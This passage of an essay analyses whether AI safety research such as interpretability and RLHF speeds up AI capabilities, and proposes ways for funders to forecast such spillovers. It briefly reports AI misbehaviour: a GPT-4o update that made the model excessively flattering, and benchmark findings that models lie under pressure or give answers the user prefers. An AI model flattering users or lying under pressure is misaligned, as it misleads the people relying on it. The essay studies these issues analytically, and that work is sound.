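Interpretability deserves some credit for these models, but probably not most of it. Gu and his colleagues had been developing state space models since 2020, before anyone had described induction heads, and they had an obvious reason to try them on language. When the early versions failed, they would have had reason to look for the cause, and the associative recall test was already available. The interpretability research may have saved them some months, but probably not years.

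### Interpretability in training and debugging

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several more improvements that came from studying the inside of models. For example, researchers noticed that vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches, were using some patches of plain background as scratch space, which spoiled the record of what was in those patches. Adding a few blank tokens, called registers, gave the models separate scratch space.

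Another example involves attention sinks. Language models often direct much of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, even when those tokens mean little, apparently because each attention head has to attend to something. In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models whose attention heads can attend to nothing, and its documentation cites the research on attention sinks. Here a leading company seems to have used interpretability research in its models, something Chan had not seen in 2023.

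However, much of this research was meant to make models faster or more accurate. Potts counts any careful study of how networks behave as interpretability, including informal analysis by people who were trying to fix something. By that definition, interpretability has contributed a lot to capabilities, and Potts thinks it unfair to say that it has had little to do with AI's main achievements. If we count only work done for the sake of safety, the best examples are still H3, Hyena and their descendants. A 2024 citation analysis by Marius Mosbach and colleagues found that researchers often cite interpretability papers, but that the papers have had limited practical influence on other work.

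Developers have also begun to use interpretability during training. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere identified patterns of activity in language models that correspond to traits such as flattery and making things up. When they added the pattern for an unwanted trait while training a model on flawed data, the model learned less of the trait itself and behaved better once they removed the pattern. The models lost little general ability. In 2026 researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used a model's internal signs of uncertainty about facts as a reward in reinforcement learning. Afterwards the model made things up less than half as often, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same.

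Like RLHF, these methods can make a model safer and easier to sell with little effect on its test scores. In a 2025 essay on interpretability, Amodei, now head of Anthropic, wrote that companies avoid AI in some financial and safety-critical settings because they can't rule out rare but serious mistakes, and that the law requires lenders to explain mortgage decisions. Better interpretability could therefore open more industries to AI even if test scores didn't rise. Goodfire's *On optimism for interpretability* points out that developers already have complete access to a model's weights and activity, so the remaining difficulty is knowing how to read them.

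There is less evidence that companies depend on these tools. In 2025 an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, made it excessively flattering. Potts notes that, as far as the public knows, people spotted the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. Neither step appears to have relied on examining the model's internals. If interpretability had become essential to product development by then, this would have been an obvious time to use it.

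### Scoring the forecasts of 2019 to 2023

None of these forecasts came with a probability, and most had no date, but we can compare them with what has happened so far.

| Forecast | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Olah, 2019: returns on interpretability will come before it speeds up AI | Little speed-up: right so far. Returns for safety: modest |
| Unnamed participant, 2023: almost no spillover | Close for the leading language models of the time, too strong for the field as a whole |
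| Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023: usefulness for safety and capabilities will rise together | Some early signs in training methods, but nobody has measured it |
| *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, 2023: designs like H3 and Hyena are unlikely to become the state of the art | Right for the two originals in language, wrong for Hyena in genomics, unclear for Mamba hybrids |
| Soares, 2023: serious capability gains will come before interpretability "saves us" | Neither has clearly happened |

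So far, predictions that interpretability would add little to capabilities have held up better than similar predictions about RLHF. Olah was right that trial and error would be hard to beat, but it is less clear that he was right about the benefits for safety. Potts, who is optimistic about the field, wrote in 2025 that he still had no safety success story to point to.

The small spillover has two possible explanations. Understanding a model may be a poor way to improve it, in which case the effect should stay small even if interpretability becomes good enough to make AI much safer. Or researchers may not yet understand models well enough to do much with them, as Nanda and Soares thought, in which case the spillover should grow as the tools improve. The results from H3 and from training on internal signals slightly favour the second explanation, because in both cases a fairly basic insight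 produced a measurable gain. If that explanation is correct, Critch's prediction that interpretability would become a bottleneck in product development by 2030 could still come true.

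## Which signals would have separated the spillovers from the false alarms

RLHF, scaling laws and interpretability had some features in common. For example, AI companies had a use for all three, and the papers on them mentioned uses beyond safety. But people discuss these cases because they spilled over, or looked likely to, so we can't learn from them whether the same features were just as common in safety research that did nothing for capabilities. Statisticians call this problem selection on the outcome.

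Suppose 5 of 100 safety projects will produce a large spillover. One signal flags 80 percent of those 5 and 20 percent of the other 95. Another signal flags 80 percent of both groups, so it is useless for telling them apart.

| | Real spillovers flagged | Other projects flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged projects that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful signal | 4 | 19 | 23 | 17% |
| Useless signal | 4 | 76 | 80 | 5% |

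Large spillovers are rare, so most of the useful signal's warnings are still false alarms. Both signals flag four of the five real spillovers, and they differ only in how many of the other 95 cases they flag. Someone who studied only the five spillovers would therefore think the two signals equally good.

The history of the three famous cases suggests six signals that a funder might have used:

1. Developers of AI say they want the result.
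2. The method removes a known obstacle to selling a product.
3. Scores on the safety measure rise with general capability.
4. The method is cheap and works better as models get larger.
5. Other groups are working on the same thing.
6. The authors name general uses for their work.

### Demand from developers and customers

Developers often want things that research can't yet give them, so their demand helps a funder predict what will happen if the research works, but is weak evidence that it will work. In 2019 almost all the machine learning researchers Olah asked wanted interpretability to help them improve their models, and seven years later it has done so only a little. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside noted that research on making models transparent had plenty of funding, including tens of millions of dollars from the US military research agency DARPA, but they thought it was having no effect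 on capabilities. (They seem to have overlooked the image classifier that Zeiler and Fergus improved in 2013.) They also pointed out that Tesla was trying to make its cars more reliable with petabytes of driving data and still hadn't solved the problem.

A stronger signal is that a method has already removed an obstacle to selling a product. It wasn't clear that RLHF had done this until OpenAI published its InstructGPT results in March 2022. In 2020, RLHF had mainly produced better summaries of Reddit posts, which few companies were trying to sell. A funder relying on this signal would therefore have had about eight months' warning of ChatGPT, after most of the research was finished.

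Scaling laws removed an obstacle to investment, but their absence had not stopped customers from buying language models. A funder who looked only for obstacles to product sales would have missed scaling laws.

### Moving along the trend or off it

Hendrycks and Woodside proposed testing whether a safety method does more than make a model generally better. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate the idea with a plot showing how accurately different image classifiers label ordinary photographs and how well they detect unfamiliar ones. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at detection too, so a researcher can improve detection along the existing trend just by building a more accurate classifier. A method that improves detection without changing accuracy departs from that trend.

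In an invented example, each extra point of accuracy usually comes with two extra points of detection.

| Method | Gain in accuracy | Gain in detection | Detection gain the trend predicts | Gain beyond the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Method A is effectively capabilities research. Method C improves safety more than A does but has the same spillover. A funder who wants to avoid spillovers therefore has to look at the gain in accuracy as well as the distance from the trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend reporting both the safety gain and the effect on general capabilities, and suggest that more cautious researchers aim for methods like B.

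Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined the tests that researchers use to measure safety. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They then combined each model's scores into a single capabilities score, using the weights that made the combined score vary most between models. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the test results.

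Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how well the rankings agreed. The measure they used, Spearman's correlation, is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks (the formula assumes no ties). Identical rankings give 100 percent and opposite ones give −100 percent. If there are five models, and the first two swap places and so do the last two, then Σd² = 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 80 percent. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 81.5 percent between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams. They count anything below 40 percent as low.

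| What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognises everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Gives good answers in conversation, as graded by another model (MT-Bench) | 79% |
| Wins users' votes against other models (Chatbot Arena) | 62% |
| Resists jailbreaks, prompts that people write to get around safety training | −31% |
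| Doesn't just repeat the answer the user prefers | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety tests examined correlated strongly with capability. Safety scores for weapons knowledge correlated negatively with capability, as we should expect, because a model that knows more biology also knows more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the same point by comparing GPT-5, which might help someone design a weapon, with GPT-2, which couldn't.

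How strongly a safety property correlates with capabilities can depend on how researchers measure it. Ren and colleagues tested calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70 percent of the time when it is 70 percent confident, for example. A direct measure of calibration error had only a 20 percent correlation with accuracy. The Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation, because it also rewards a model for answering more questions correctly.

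### What the correlations can predict

These correlations show that more capable models do better on a safety test. Forecasting a spillover requires evidence of the reverse, that work on the safety problem makes models more capable, which the correlations don't imply. Better classifiers detect unfamiliar images more easily, for example, but most detection research looks for a better way to read a finished classifier's outputs. As Hendrycks and Woodside point out, such research can hardly make the classifier more capable.

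The results for RLHF also depend on what counts as capability. The figures for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena show that models people like tend to be capable, so training for people's approval looks risky. But RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. If a funder had measured capability by exams, RLHF would have looked like method B, the safest in the invented example, even though it had one of the largest commercial effects of any safety research.

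Ren and colleagues may have been too pessimistic in concluding that it is difficult to predict which safety tests will be independent of capability, and that verbal arguments are a poor guide. In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that making models more truthful would partly mean making them more accurate, and TruthfulQA turned out to track capability closely. Hendrycks and Woodside saw little evidence that honesty, meaning saying what you believe, would improve by default. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) later tested whether models lie under pressure, and found a correlation of −60 percent between honesty and training computation across 27 models. These were not blind predictions, since Hendrycks supplied the idea for the 2024 study and had seen earlier measurements of some of these properties, but they suggest that an expert can do better than guess.

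Scores on later tests of how models behave, rather than what they know, have mostly been only weakly related to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.10 between a model's general quality and its reluctance to take dangerous actions. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests whether models can apply human rights to people's actual lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability and 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

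The correlations can also change with the models tested and the scoring method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) audited four safety tests for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Among the first nine models tested, the correlation between general knowledge and correctly recognising harmless records was 0.85, but with 20 models it was 0.16. When R-Judge was scored by average accuracy on harmless and unsafe records instead, the correlation with knowledge was 0.71.

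Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between two of the safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

This signal would have been nearly useless for RLHF in 2020, because there were only a few large language models to compare and the chat models that Ren and colleagues used didn't exist yet. A funder could have asked whether people prefer more capable models, as Hendrycks and Woodside later argued they do, but couldn't have measured the correlation reliably.

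### Methods that are cheap and improve with scale

RLHF looked cheap and promising on this measure by 2020, when it had improved summaries more than making the model ten times larger did. Scaling studies cost little compared with the models they were about, and their subject was what improves with scale.

Adversarial robustness is a contrasting case. An attacker can often make an image classifier mistake one object for another by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The usual defence, adversarial training, is to generate such images during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. In 2022 Hendrycks and Woodside wrote that this dramatically reduced accuracy on ordinary images, and that there was no economically feasible way to gain robustness by scaling up. No model had reached human-level robustness even on MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits.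 A company that used adversarial training would have had to pay more for a classifier that was less accurate on most of its customers' pictures.

The loss of accuracy was good evidence that robustness research would not make models more capable, and anyone could have measured it in advance. Some people had expected that it would, since a classifier that copes with harder images might also have learned more about images in general.

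Unfortunately, funders also want safety methods to be cheap and to improve with scale. Ren and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a new safety technique partly by whether it makes models safer as they grow, because scaling then helps solve the problem. Such methods appeal to companies for the same reason. A funder who rejected all of them would be left with expensive methods that stop working on large models.

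### Other people working on the same thing

If several groups are working on a method, companies are more likely to use it, but each group makes less difference to when that happens. Suppose each rival group would take four years on average to find a method, with the same chance of success every month. With *n* independent rivals, the first would find it after 48/*n* months on average. The chances of uptake below are invented.

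| Rival groups | Expected wait without the safety team | Chance that companies use the method | Expected time saved by the safety team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 months | 20% | 9.6 months |
| 4 | 12 months | 50% | 6 months |
| 12 | 4 months | 80% | 3.2 months |

Between the top and bottom rows, uptake becomes four times as likely while the safety team's expected contribution falls by two thirds. A forecaster should therefore expect uptake to be more likely when there are more rival groups, but should usually expect the team's counterfactual contribution to be smaller. An exception would arise if the chance of uptake with one rival were only 5 percent, because the expected time saved would then be 2.4 months, less than in the crowded field.

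It also matters who the rivals are, because a second group with customers is probably better evidence of future uptake than a hundred academic papers. The rivals in scaling research included Baidu, which wanted to improve its products. Adversarial robustness had plenty of academic attention. By 2022 one paper on it had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs had a little over 1,000, and Hendrycks and Woodside rated robustness among the least neglected areas on their list. Yet this research didn't lead companies to more capable models.

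### Uses that the authors name

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, both good and bad. The statements gave a large set of researchers' predictions about their own work, most of which was unrelated to safety. If researchers whose work had large spillovers named general uses more often than other researchers did, a funder could have used the statements to help forecast spillovers.

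Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, classified a random sample of 300 statements.

| What the authors discussed | Share of statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Usefulness beyond the original problem | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| When the effects might appear | 10% |
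| Work and employment | 6% |

If the sample was typical, about 570 of the conference's 1,898 papers mentioned efficiency. Even if ten of those papers went on to make AI much more capable, a funder who worried about all 570 would have been wrong about more than 98 percent of them. Forecasts of timing were rare and typically distinguished only between immediate and later effects.

More specific predictions might be more informative. The 2020 paper on summarising with human feedback, which appeared at the same conference, warned of mass automation. Only 19 of the 300 sampled statements discussed work or employment, and some of those were about making people more productive. The warning was therefore unusual enough to deserve closer attention, although nobody seems to have checked how often such warnings came true.

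Most authors didn't put much effort into forecasting. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) examined all 1,898 statements, which averaged 169 words. About 10 percent of papers, and 25 percent of theory papers, effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The statements tended to use more positive words than negative ones, though Ashurst and colleagues call their word counts a crude measure. They also cite a small survey in which the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021.

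More effort wouldn't necessarily have helped. The GPT-3 paper had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's social effects, yet the statement didn't mention the race to build larger models.

### The signals applied to eight cases

Five comparison cases help show which signals would have raised false alarms. Adversarial robustness and the detection of unfamiliar inputs are established fields with no known large effect on capabilities. Agent foundations, the mathematics of agents, has no known spillover either, though MIRI's secrecy means outsiders can't be sure.

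The remaining two come from scalable oversight, which is research on supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. In step-by-step supervision, people judge each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its final answer. This should discourage a model from reaching good answers through bad reasoning, but it can also make the model better at mathematics. Ren and colleagues complained in 2024 that researchers increasingly used the term "scalable oversight" for this kind of feedback and for improving mathematics scores. It is unclear how much step-by-step supervision advanced capabilities, particularly since companies can also train models by checking only the final answer, which takes much less human work.

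GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Its creators wrote that the difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". In such an experiment, a non-expert could try to get the right answer from a more knowledgeable AI, and researchers could check the result against the answer experts had supplied. Hard questions with known answers are also well suited to measuring capability. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 78 percent between GPQA scores and general capability, and by 2026 Wang and colleagues were using GPQA as one of their two measures of models' knowledge. Developers compete on popular tests, so GPQA may have sped up progress a little, although they had other tests to aim for.

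In the table, "later" marks an entry that needed evidence from after the date shown. A funder could have filled in the other entries at the time.

| Case and date | Developers want it | Removes a sales obstacle | Score rises with capability | Cheap and improves with scale | Others working on it | General uses named | Large spillover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning, end of 2020 | Partly | Yes (later) | Yes (later) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
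| Scaling studies, January 2020 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Interpretability, mid-2022 | Yes | No | Not measured | No | Yes | Yes | Small so far |
| Adversarial robustness, mid-2022 | Partly | No | Depends on the test (later) | No | Yes | Some | None known |
| Detecting unfamiliar inputs, mid-2022 | Unclear | No | Partly | Partly | Some | Few | None known |
| Agent foundations, end of 2020 | No | No | No measure | No | Few | Few | None known |
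| Step-by-step supervision, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes (later) | Not cheap | Yes (later) | Yes (later) | Size unknown |
| GPQA, on release in 2023 | Unclear | No | Yes | Cheap to run | Yes | No, oversight | Size unknown |

Ren and colleagues found that the relationship between adversarial robustness and ordinary accuracy depends on the test. Performance on naturally confusing photographs had a 98 percent correlation with ordinary accuracy, while resistance to deliberately altered pixels had a correlation of −42 percent.

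A funder who counted the clear yeses available at the time would have given scaling studies five, preference learning three and interpretability three. The count would have picked out scaling, but it wouldn't have separated RLHF from interpretability, which has had a much smaller effect. Demand, rival groups and general uses all pointed to interpretability at least as strongly as to RLHF.

Low cost and improvement with scale, taken together as one signal, best separated the spillovers from the false alarms. Both large spillovers had this feature, and none of the four cases with small or no known effects clearly had it. This is weak evidence, because a signal with yes-or-no values assigned at random would sort all six cases correctly one time in 64, and at least one of six such signals would do so about 9 percent of the time. The real chance of a lucky fit is higher, because several entries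 are debatable and anyone filling in the table today knows how the cases turned out.

Combining signals would help if they were independent. In the example of 100 projects, two independent signals, each as good as the useful one, would both flag about 3.2 of the real spillovers and 3.8 of the other projects, so 46 percent of the projects that both flagged would be real spillovers. But developers often say they want something because its absence is holding back sales, so those two signals would often flag the same projects. If they always did, the figure would stay at 17 percent.

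A fair test would start from a list written before the outcomes were known and check what happened in every area on it. Hendrycks and Woodside's 2022 list covers 12 areas and discusses the likely capabilities externalities of each, but they chose areas where they thought researchers could avoid externalities. Checking those 12 would show how many spillovers they failed to predict, but almost nothing about how often their warnings were false alarms. Critch's 2020 list of ten areas is better because he expected companies to exploit some of them and not others, although it doesn't include scaling laws.

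## How a funder could forecast spillovers before making a grant

A funder deciding on applications can't wait for that kind of test, but they can write down a forecast for every grant and have a record to learn from in a few years. Researchers already have a form for describing possible spillovers, and some funders have published rules or judgements about them, but none of the examples below includes a probability that anyone could later score.

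### X-risk sheets

In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers attach an "X-risk sheet" to their papers. X-risk is short for existential risk, meaning the risk of something that permanently limits humanity's future. Six of the sheet's 15 questions concern the balance between safety and general capabilities. Researchers explain why their work improves safety more than capabilities, and describe how it could speed up capabilities or bring existential risks closer. They also tick boxes for warning signs. One box, which would have applied to RLHF, is for work that helps models with planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions.

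Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in several sheets as examples. One is for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. Its creators had modified a popular software library to make GPT-2 produce text faster. The sheet lists this as only a minor contribution to capabilities, because other tools already gave similar speedups. This answer is useful because it identifies a specific by-product and addresses what would have happened without it.

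Some researchers took up the idea. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022), the workshop's organisers offered $50,000 in prizes for papers that adequately explained how they related to existential risk. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, studied how RLHF should handle human judges who know more about some subjects than others. On their sheet, they wrote that better reward models might further improve language models' capabilities and let people with less expertise train advanced systems. They expected this kind of work to be good on balance but weren't sure. The paper came out the same month as ChatGPT, too late to be an early warning, but Daniels-Koch and Freedman were unusually frank about their own line of research.

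Other answers are less helpful. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) concedes only that its framework could speed up AI in the way any comprehensive model of society might. *Representation Engineering* (2023), on reading and altering the patterns inside a model, argues that such changes to a fixed model don't broadly improve its general capabilities. That may be true, but a company could still find the altered model easier to sell. The sheet for *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a test of knowledge useful for weapons, mentions misuse but not faster AI progress. Hendrycks co-wrote the last two papers, so they are weak evidence that the sheets spread widely.

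Another question on the sheet is whether a method greatly reduces capabilities or "economic utility". A yes counts against the method, because companies under competitive pressure won't use it. But the large spillovers also came from methods that caused little such loss, so an author could give a reassuring "no" for exactly the methods a funder should examine most closely.

### What funders ask for

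The US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a $20 million call for proposals, with Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures. It excluded projects that would make a system safer mainly as a "downstream effect" of better scores on ordinary measures of performance, such as accuracy on standard tasks. RLHF would probably not have been excluded, since it barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. NSF also suggested that safety might require ways to improve performance by adapting a system's internal logic, which is close to the deliberate design that Olah expected to speed up AI.

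NSF's extra review criteria covered the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and how the researchers would validate it, but not who else might use the results. Grantees had to submit a final report within 120 days of the grant's end. The report on a three-year grant that began in mid-2017 would have arrived in autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

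Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research. Applicants first submitted a 300-word summary, and those who advanced submitted their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. In *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas, Open Philanthropy said it wanted proposals on jailbreaks to study models that competently pursue bad goals rather than models that merely make mistakes. It expected developers to fix the mistakes anyway as they made models more capable. This is a sensible test of whether research would improve safety beyond what developers would do anyway, but a project can pass it and still have a large spillover.

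MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with the same funder under its new name and mentions write-ups on the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible grants. RLHF would have looked good on all three in 2017. It addressed an important problem that few people were working on, and Christiano's team soon made progress.

The closest thing to a spillover forecast is in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help people forecast and reason. The funder planned to spend $8 million to $10 million, and considered whether the projects might speed up AI by producing useful training data or encouraging developers to pursue higher benchmark scores. It judged that the net effect was "more likely to be positive", partly because the sum was modest and the projects would build on existing models without fundamentally improving them. This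 was not a proper forecast because it lacked a probability and a date. In February 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund, though it would still evaluate the proposals it had received.

Some funders want companies to use the results of the research they fund. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which awarded grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. AISI also offers applicants investment from private funders to accelerate "commercial alignment solutions". Such a funder needs to know how much a method would speed up AI development in general once companies adopted it.

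Funders have time to ask about spillovers before they make a grant. AISI's *The Alignment Project* (2025) gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their full applications with a research sponsor, then made decisions three to five weeks later. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* (2026), a joint call managed by the funder Schmidt Sciences, had an August deadline and promised decisions in the autumn.

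### The comparison with dual-use biology

American officials have been making similar predictions for more than a decade about dual-use biology research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also help someone cause harm. Under a 2012 federal policy, they checked projects against a list of 15 dangerous agents and toxins and seven kinds of experimental result, such as making a disease more transmissible. They had to judge whether someone could "reasonably" anticipate that the work would produce knowledge that could be directly misused.

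The policy followed an argument about two teams that had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. In late 2011 a federal advisory board recommended leaving key details out of their papers. It reversed itself a few months later after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers. The US government had already paid for the experiments, so by then it could influence only their publication.

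Even a careful initial review can fail to predict an important result. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that their modified mousepox virus had killed even some vaccinated mice. Reviewers who had considered only the project's stated aim would have had little reason to expect this.

In 2017 the US government added a review for experiments likely to make potential pandemic pathogens more dangerous. The review committee examined only a handful of projects in its first five years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, criticised the lack of a standard for what funders should reasonably anticipate. Without a standard, one reviewer might refer a project with a 5 percent chance of a dangerous result, while another might refer a project only if the chance was at least 50 percent.

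A policy issued in May 2024 combined and widened these rules, and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, and to suspend federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind in the meantime. The White House missed that deadline.

AI funders could copy two features of these rules. Reviewers had a list of specific results to look for, and the 2024 policy required researchers to keep checking for them as the work went on. But a list of pathogens has no real counterpart in AI, where a spillover is usually just a better product. AI funders could score their forecasts more easily, because companies use safety methods fairly often, while reviewers in biology may never see a catastrophe to score theirs against.

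### Writing the questions

"Will this project advance capabilities?" is too vague to score. Coefficient Giving wanted tools that break such questions into measurable parts, and preferred forecasts that depend on a decision, such as what emissions would be if a government introduced a carbon tax. A funder can do both. For an invented project on training chatbots to admit when they are unsure, due to publish at the end of 2027, the questions might be:

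1. If the grant goes ahead, will at least two of ten named AI companies have used the method in a model they sell by 31 December 2031? Company papers, documentation and on-the-record interviews count as evidence.
2. If they have, will a published comparison by that date show that paid raters prefer the model with the method at least 60 percent of the time, or that it matches the other model's test scores with at least 10 percent less computation?
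3. If the grant doesn't go ahead, will a group with no connection to the applicants publish essentially the same method by 31 December 2029? Three outside researchers, whom the funder chooses now, will decide what counts as the same.

Forecasters can use the six signals here, for example by asking whether the method is cheap and whether product teams already want it. From the answers, the funder can estimate the chance of uptake, the rough size of the gain, and how long the field would otherwise have waited. If, after the applicants publish, the chance of a rival succeeding is the same in every month until one does, an 86 percent chance of success within two years means an average wait of about 12 months.

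### From a base rate to a recorded probability

The forecasters should start from all of the funder's past grants, including forgotten ones. For example, if the funder made 60 grants at least five years ago and companies visibly used the results of six, the base rate is 10 percent. If the funder thinks companies hide about half of what they use, 20 percent is a better starting point.

A new funder might have only 20 past grants, none with known uptake. A base rate of zero would be overconfident, so the funder could add one imaginary grant with uptake and one without, which gives 1/22, or about 5 percent.

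Next, the funder asks AI builders, safety researchers and experienced forecasters for separate estimates. Builders know what their colleagues would use, but they might take the idea, so they should see a summary without technical details. Safety researchers understand the method better but may be too fond of it. Forecasters are more likely to take the base rate seriously. Everyone should write down a number before any discussion, because the first confident person tends to influence the rest. AI researchers did no better than chance at predicting which ideas would work, so a language model's estimate is worth adding.

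A funder could combine the estimates by taking the geometric mean of their odds. If the builders say 35 percent, the safety researchers 10 percent and the forecasters 20 percent, the odds are 0.54, 0.11 and 0.25. The cube root of their product is 0.246, which is a probability of 0.246/1.246, or about 20 percent. The ordinary average is 22 percent, so the choice of method makes little difference here. It makes more difference when someone gives an extreme answer, such as 0.1 percent.

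The funder then records the forecast with its reasons, and someone who had no part in the grant resolves it on the date given. Suppose companies use the results of 5 out of 50 grants. A forecaster who gave every grant a 10 percent chance would get a Brier score of 0.09. One who gave 40 percent to ten grants, four of which were used, and 2.5 percent to the other forty, one of which was used, would get 0.0675, which is better. But with only five cases of use, the improvement could easily be luck, so funders would learn faster by pooling their records.

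This needn't cost much. If 12 people each spend four hours on a proposal at $150 an hour, the total is $7,200. That is less than 1 percent of a grant in the upper tier of Schmidt Sciences' call, which *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) lists as $1 million to more than $5 million. But it would be more than a tenth of AISI's smallest grants, so for those, one staff member and a few language models would have to make the forecasts.

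### Calculating the expected acceleration

The funder can combine the three answers in a simple formula:

expected acceleration = chance of uptake × gain in the pace of AI progress × time brought forward

A funder might assume a 20 percent chance that companies will use the method. If they do, AI progress becomes 2 percent faster, and the field gets this benefit 12 months sooner than it would have without the grant. A year at the faster pace gains 0.02 × 365 = 7.3 days of progress. Multiplying this by the 20 percent chance gives an expected acceleration of about 1.5 days.

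The result is very sensitive to the inputs, and none of the alternatives below is absurd.

| Case | Chance of uptake | Gain in pace | Time brought forward | Expected acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 20% | 2% | 12 months | 1.5 days |
| Uptake unlikely | 5% | 2% | 12 months | 0.4 days |
| Uptake likely | 60% | 2% | 12 months | 4.4 days |
| Small gain | 20% | 0.5% | 12 months | 0.4 days |
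| Large gain | 20% | 10% | 12 months | 7.3 days |
| Rivals close behind | 20% | 2% | 3 months | 0.4 days |
| No serious rivals | 20% | 2% | 36 months | 4.4 days |
| All three low | 5% | 0.5% | 3 months | 33 minutes |
| All three high | 60% | 10% | 36 months | 66 days |

The gain in pace is the hardest input to estimate. Speeding up an entire field by 2 percent is a lot for one method, unless the method also attracts investment. A 1 percent chance that the method sets off a rush of spending that speeds up progress by 20 percent for two years would add 0.01 × 0.2 × 730 ≈ 1.5 days, doubling the estimate.

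Forecasters also need to estimate the gain given that companies use the method, because companies are more likely to use methods that help them a lot. For example, the method might be equally likely to be weak, with a 4 percent chance of uptake and a gain of 0.4 percent, or strong, with a 36 percent chance and a gain of 3.6 percent. The averages are still 20 percent and 2 percent, but the expected acceleration is 2.4 days, and multiplying the averages gives an estimate that is more than a third too low.

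To compare this with the safety benefit, the funder needs to measure both in days of progress. If the world spends $300 million a year on this kind of safety research, as in the example for Cotra's arithmetic, a $3 million project of average quality advances it by about 1 percent of a year, or 3.65 days. The project is then worth funding if a day of faster AI progress does less than 2.5 times as much harm as a day of faster safety research does good. If the ratio is 10, as one forum commenter guessed, the project would have to be four times as productive as the average.

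For many projects, the safety benefit also depends on uptake, since a safety method can't make models safer if no company uses it. If the whole benefit depends on uptake, a higher chance of uptake raises the expected harm and benefit in the same proportion, so it can't change which is larger. The funder should then put more effort into estimating the gain in pace and the time brought forward. Research that mainly informs regulators or warns the public is different, because it can be valuable even if companies ignore it.

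### Problems with the procedure

Applicants have a reason to play down spillovers if an honest answer could lose them the grant. The funder can ask them for facts, such as which companies have contacted them and what their code would make cheaper, and have others estimate the probabilities. It also helps to announce in advance that a likely spillover will usually lead to conditions on the grant rather than refusal. Prizes like those at the NeurIPS workshop reward people for discussing the risk, but a prize for accurate forecasts couldn't be awarded until the outcome was known.

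Rejected projects are harder to learn from, because nobody finds out whether companies would have used results that were never produced. The funder can still check whether other groups publish the same method, which resolves the third question. For a fairer comparison, the funder could choose among borderline proposals by lottery. But with 20 funded and 20 rejected, even four uptakes in the funded group and one in the rejected group would be weak evidence of a difference. If five uptakes fell among the 40 proposals at random, at least four would be in the funded group about 17 percent of the time.

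RLHF took about five years to reach a hugely popular product, by which time the staff who approved a grant may have left. Questions that can be answered within a year can help, such as whether an outside team has reproduced the result or a company has hired the lead researcher. These are easier to resolve, but the funder would have to check later whether those events predicted uptake.

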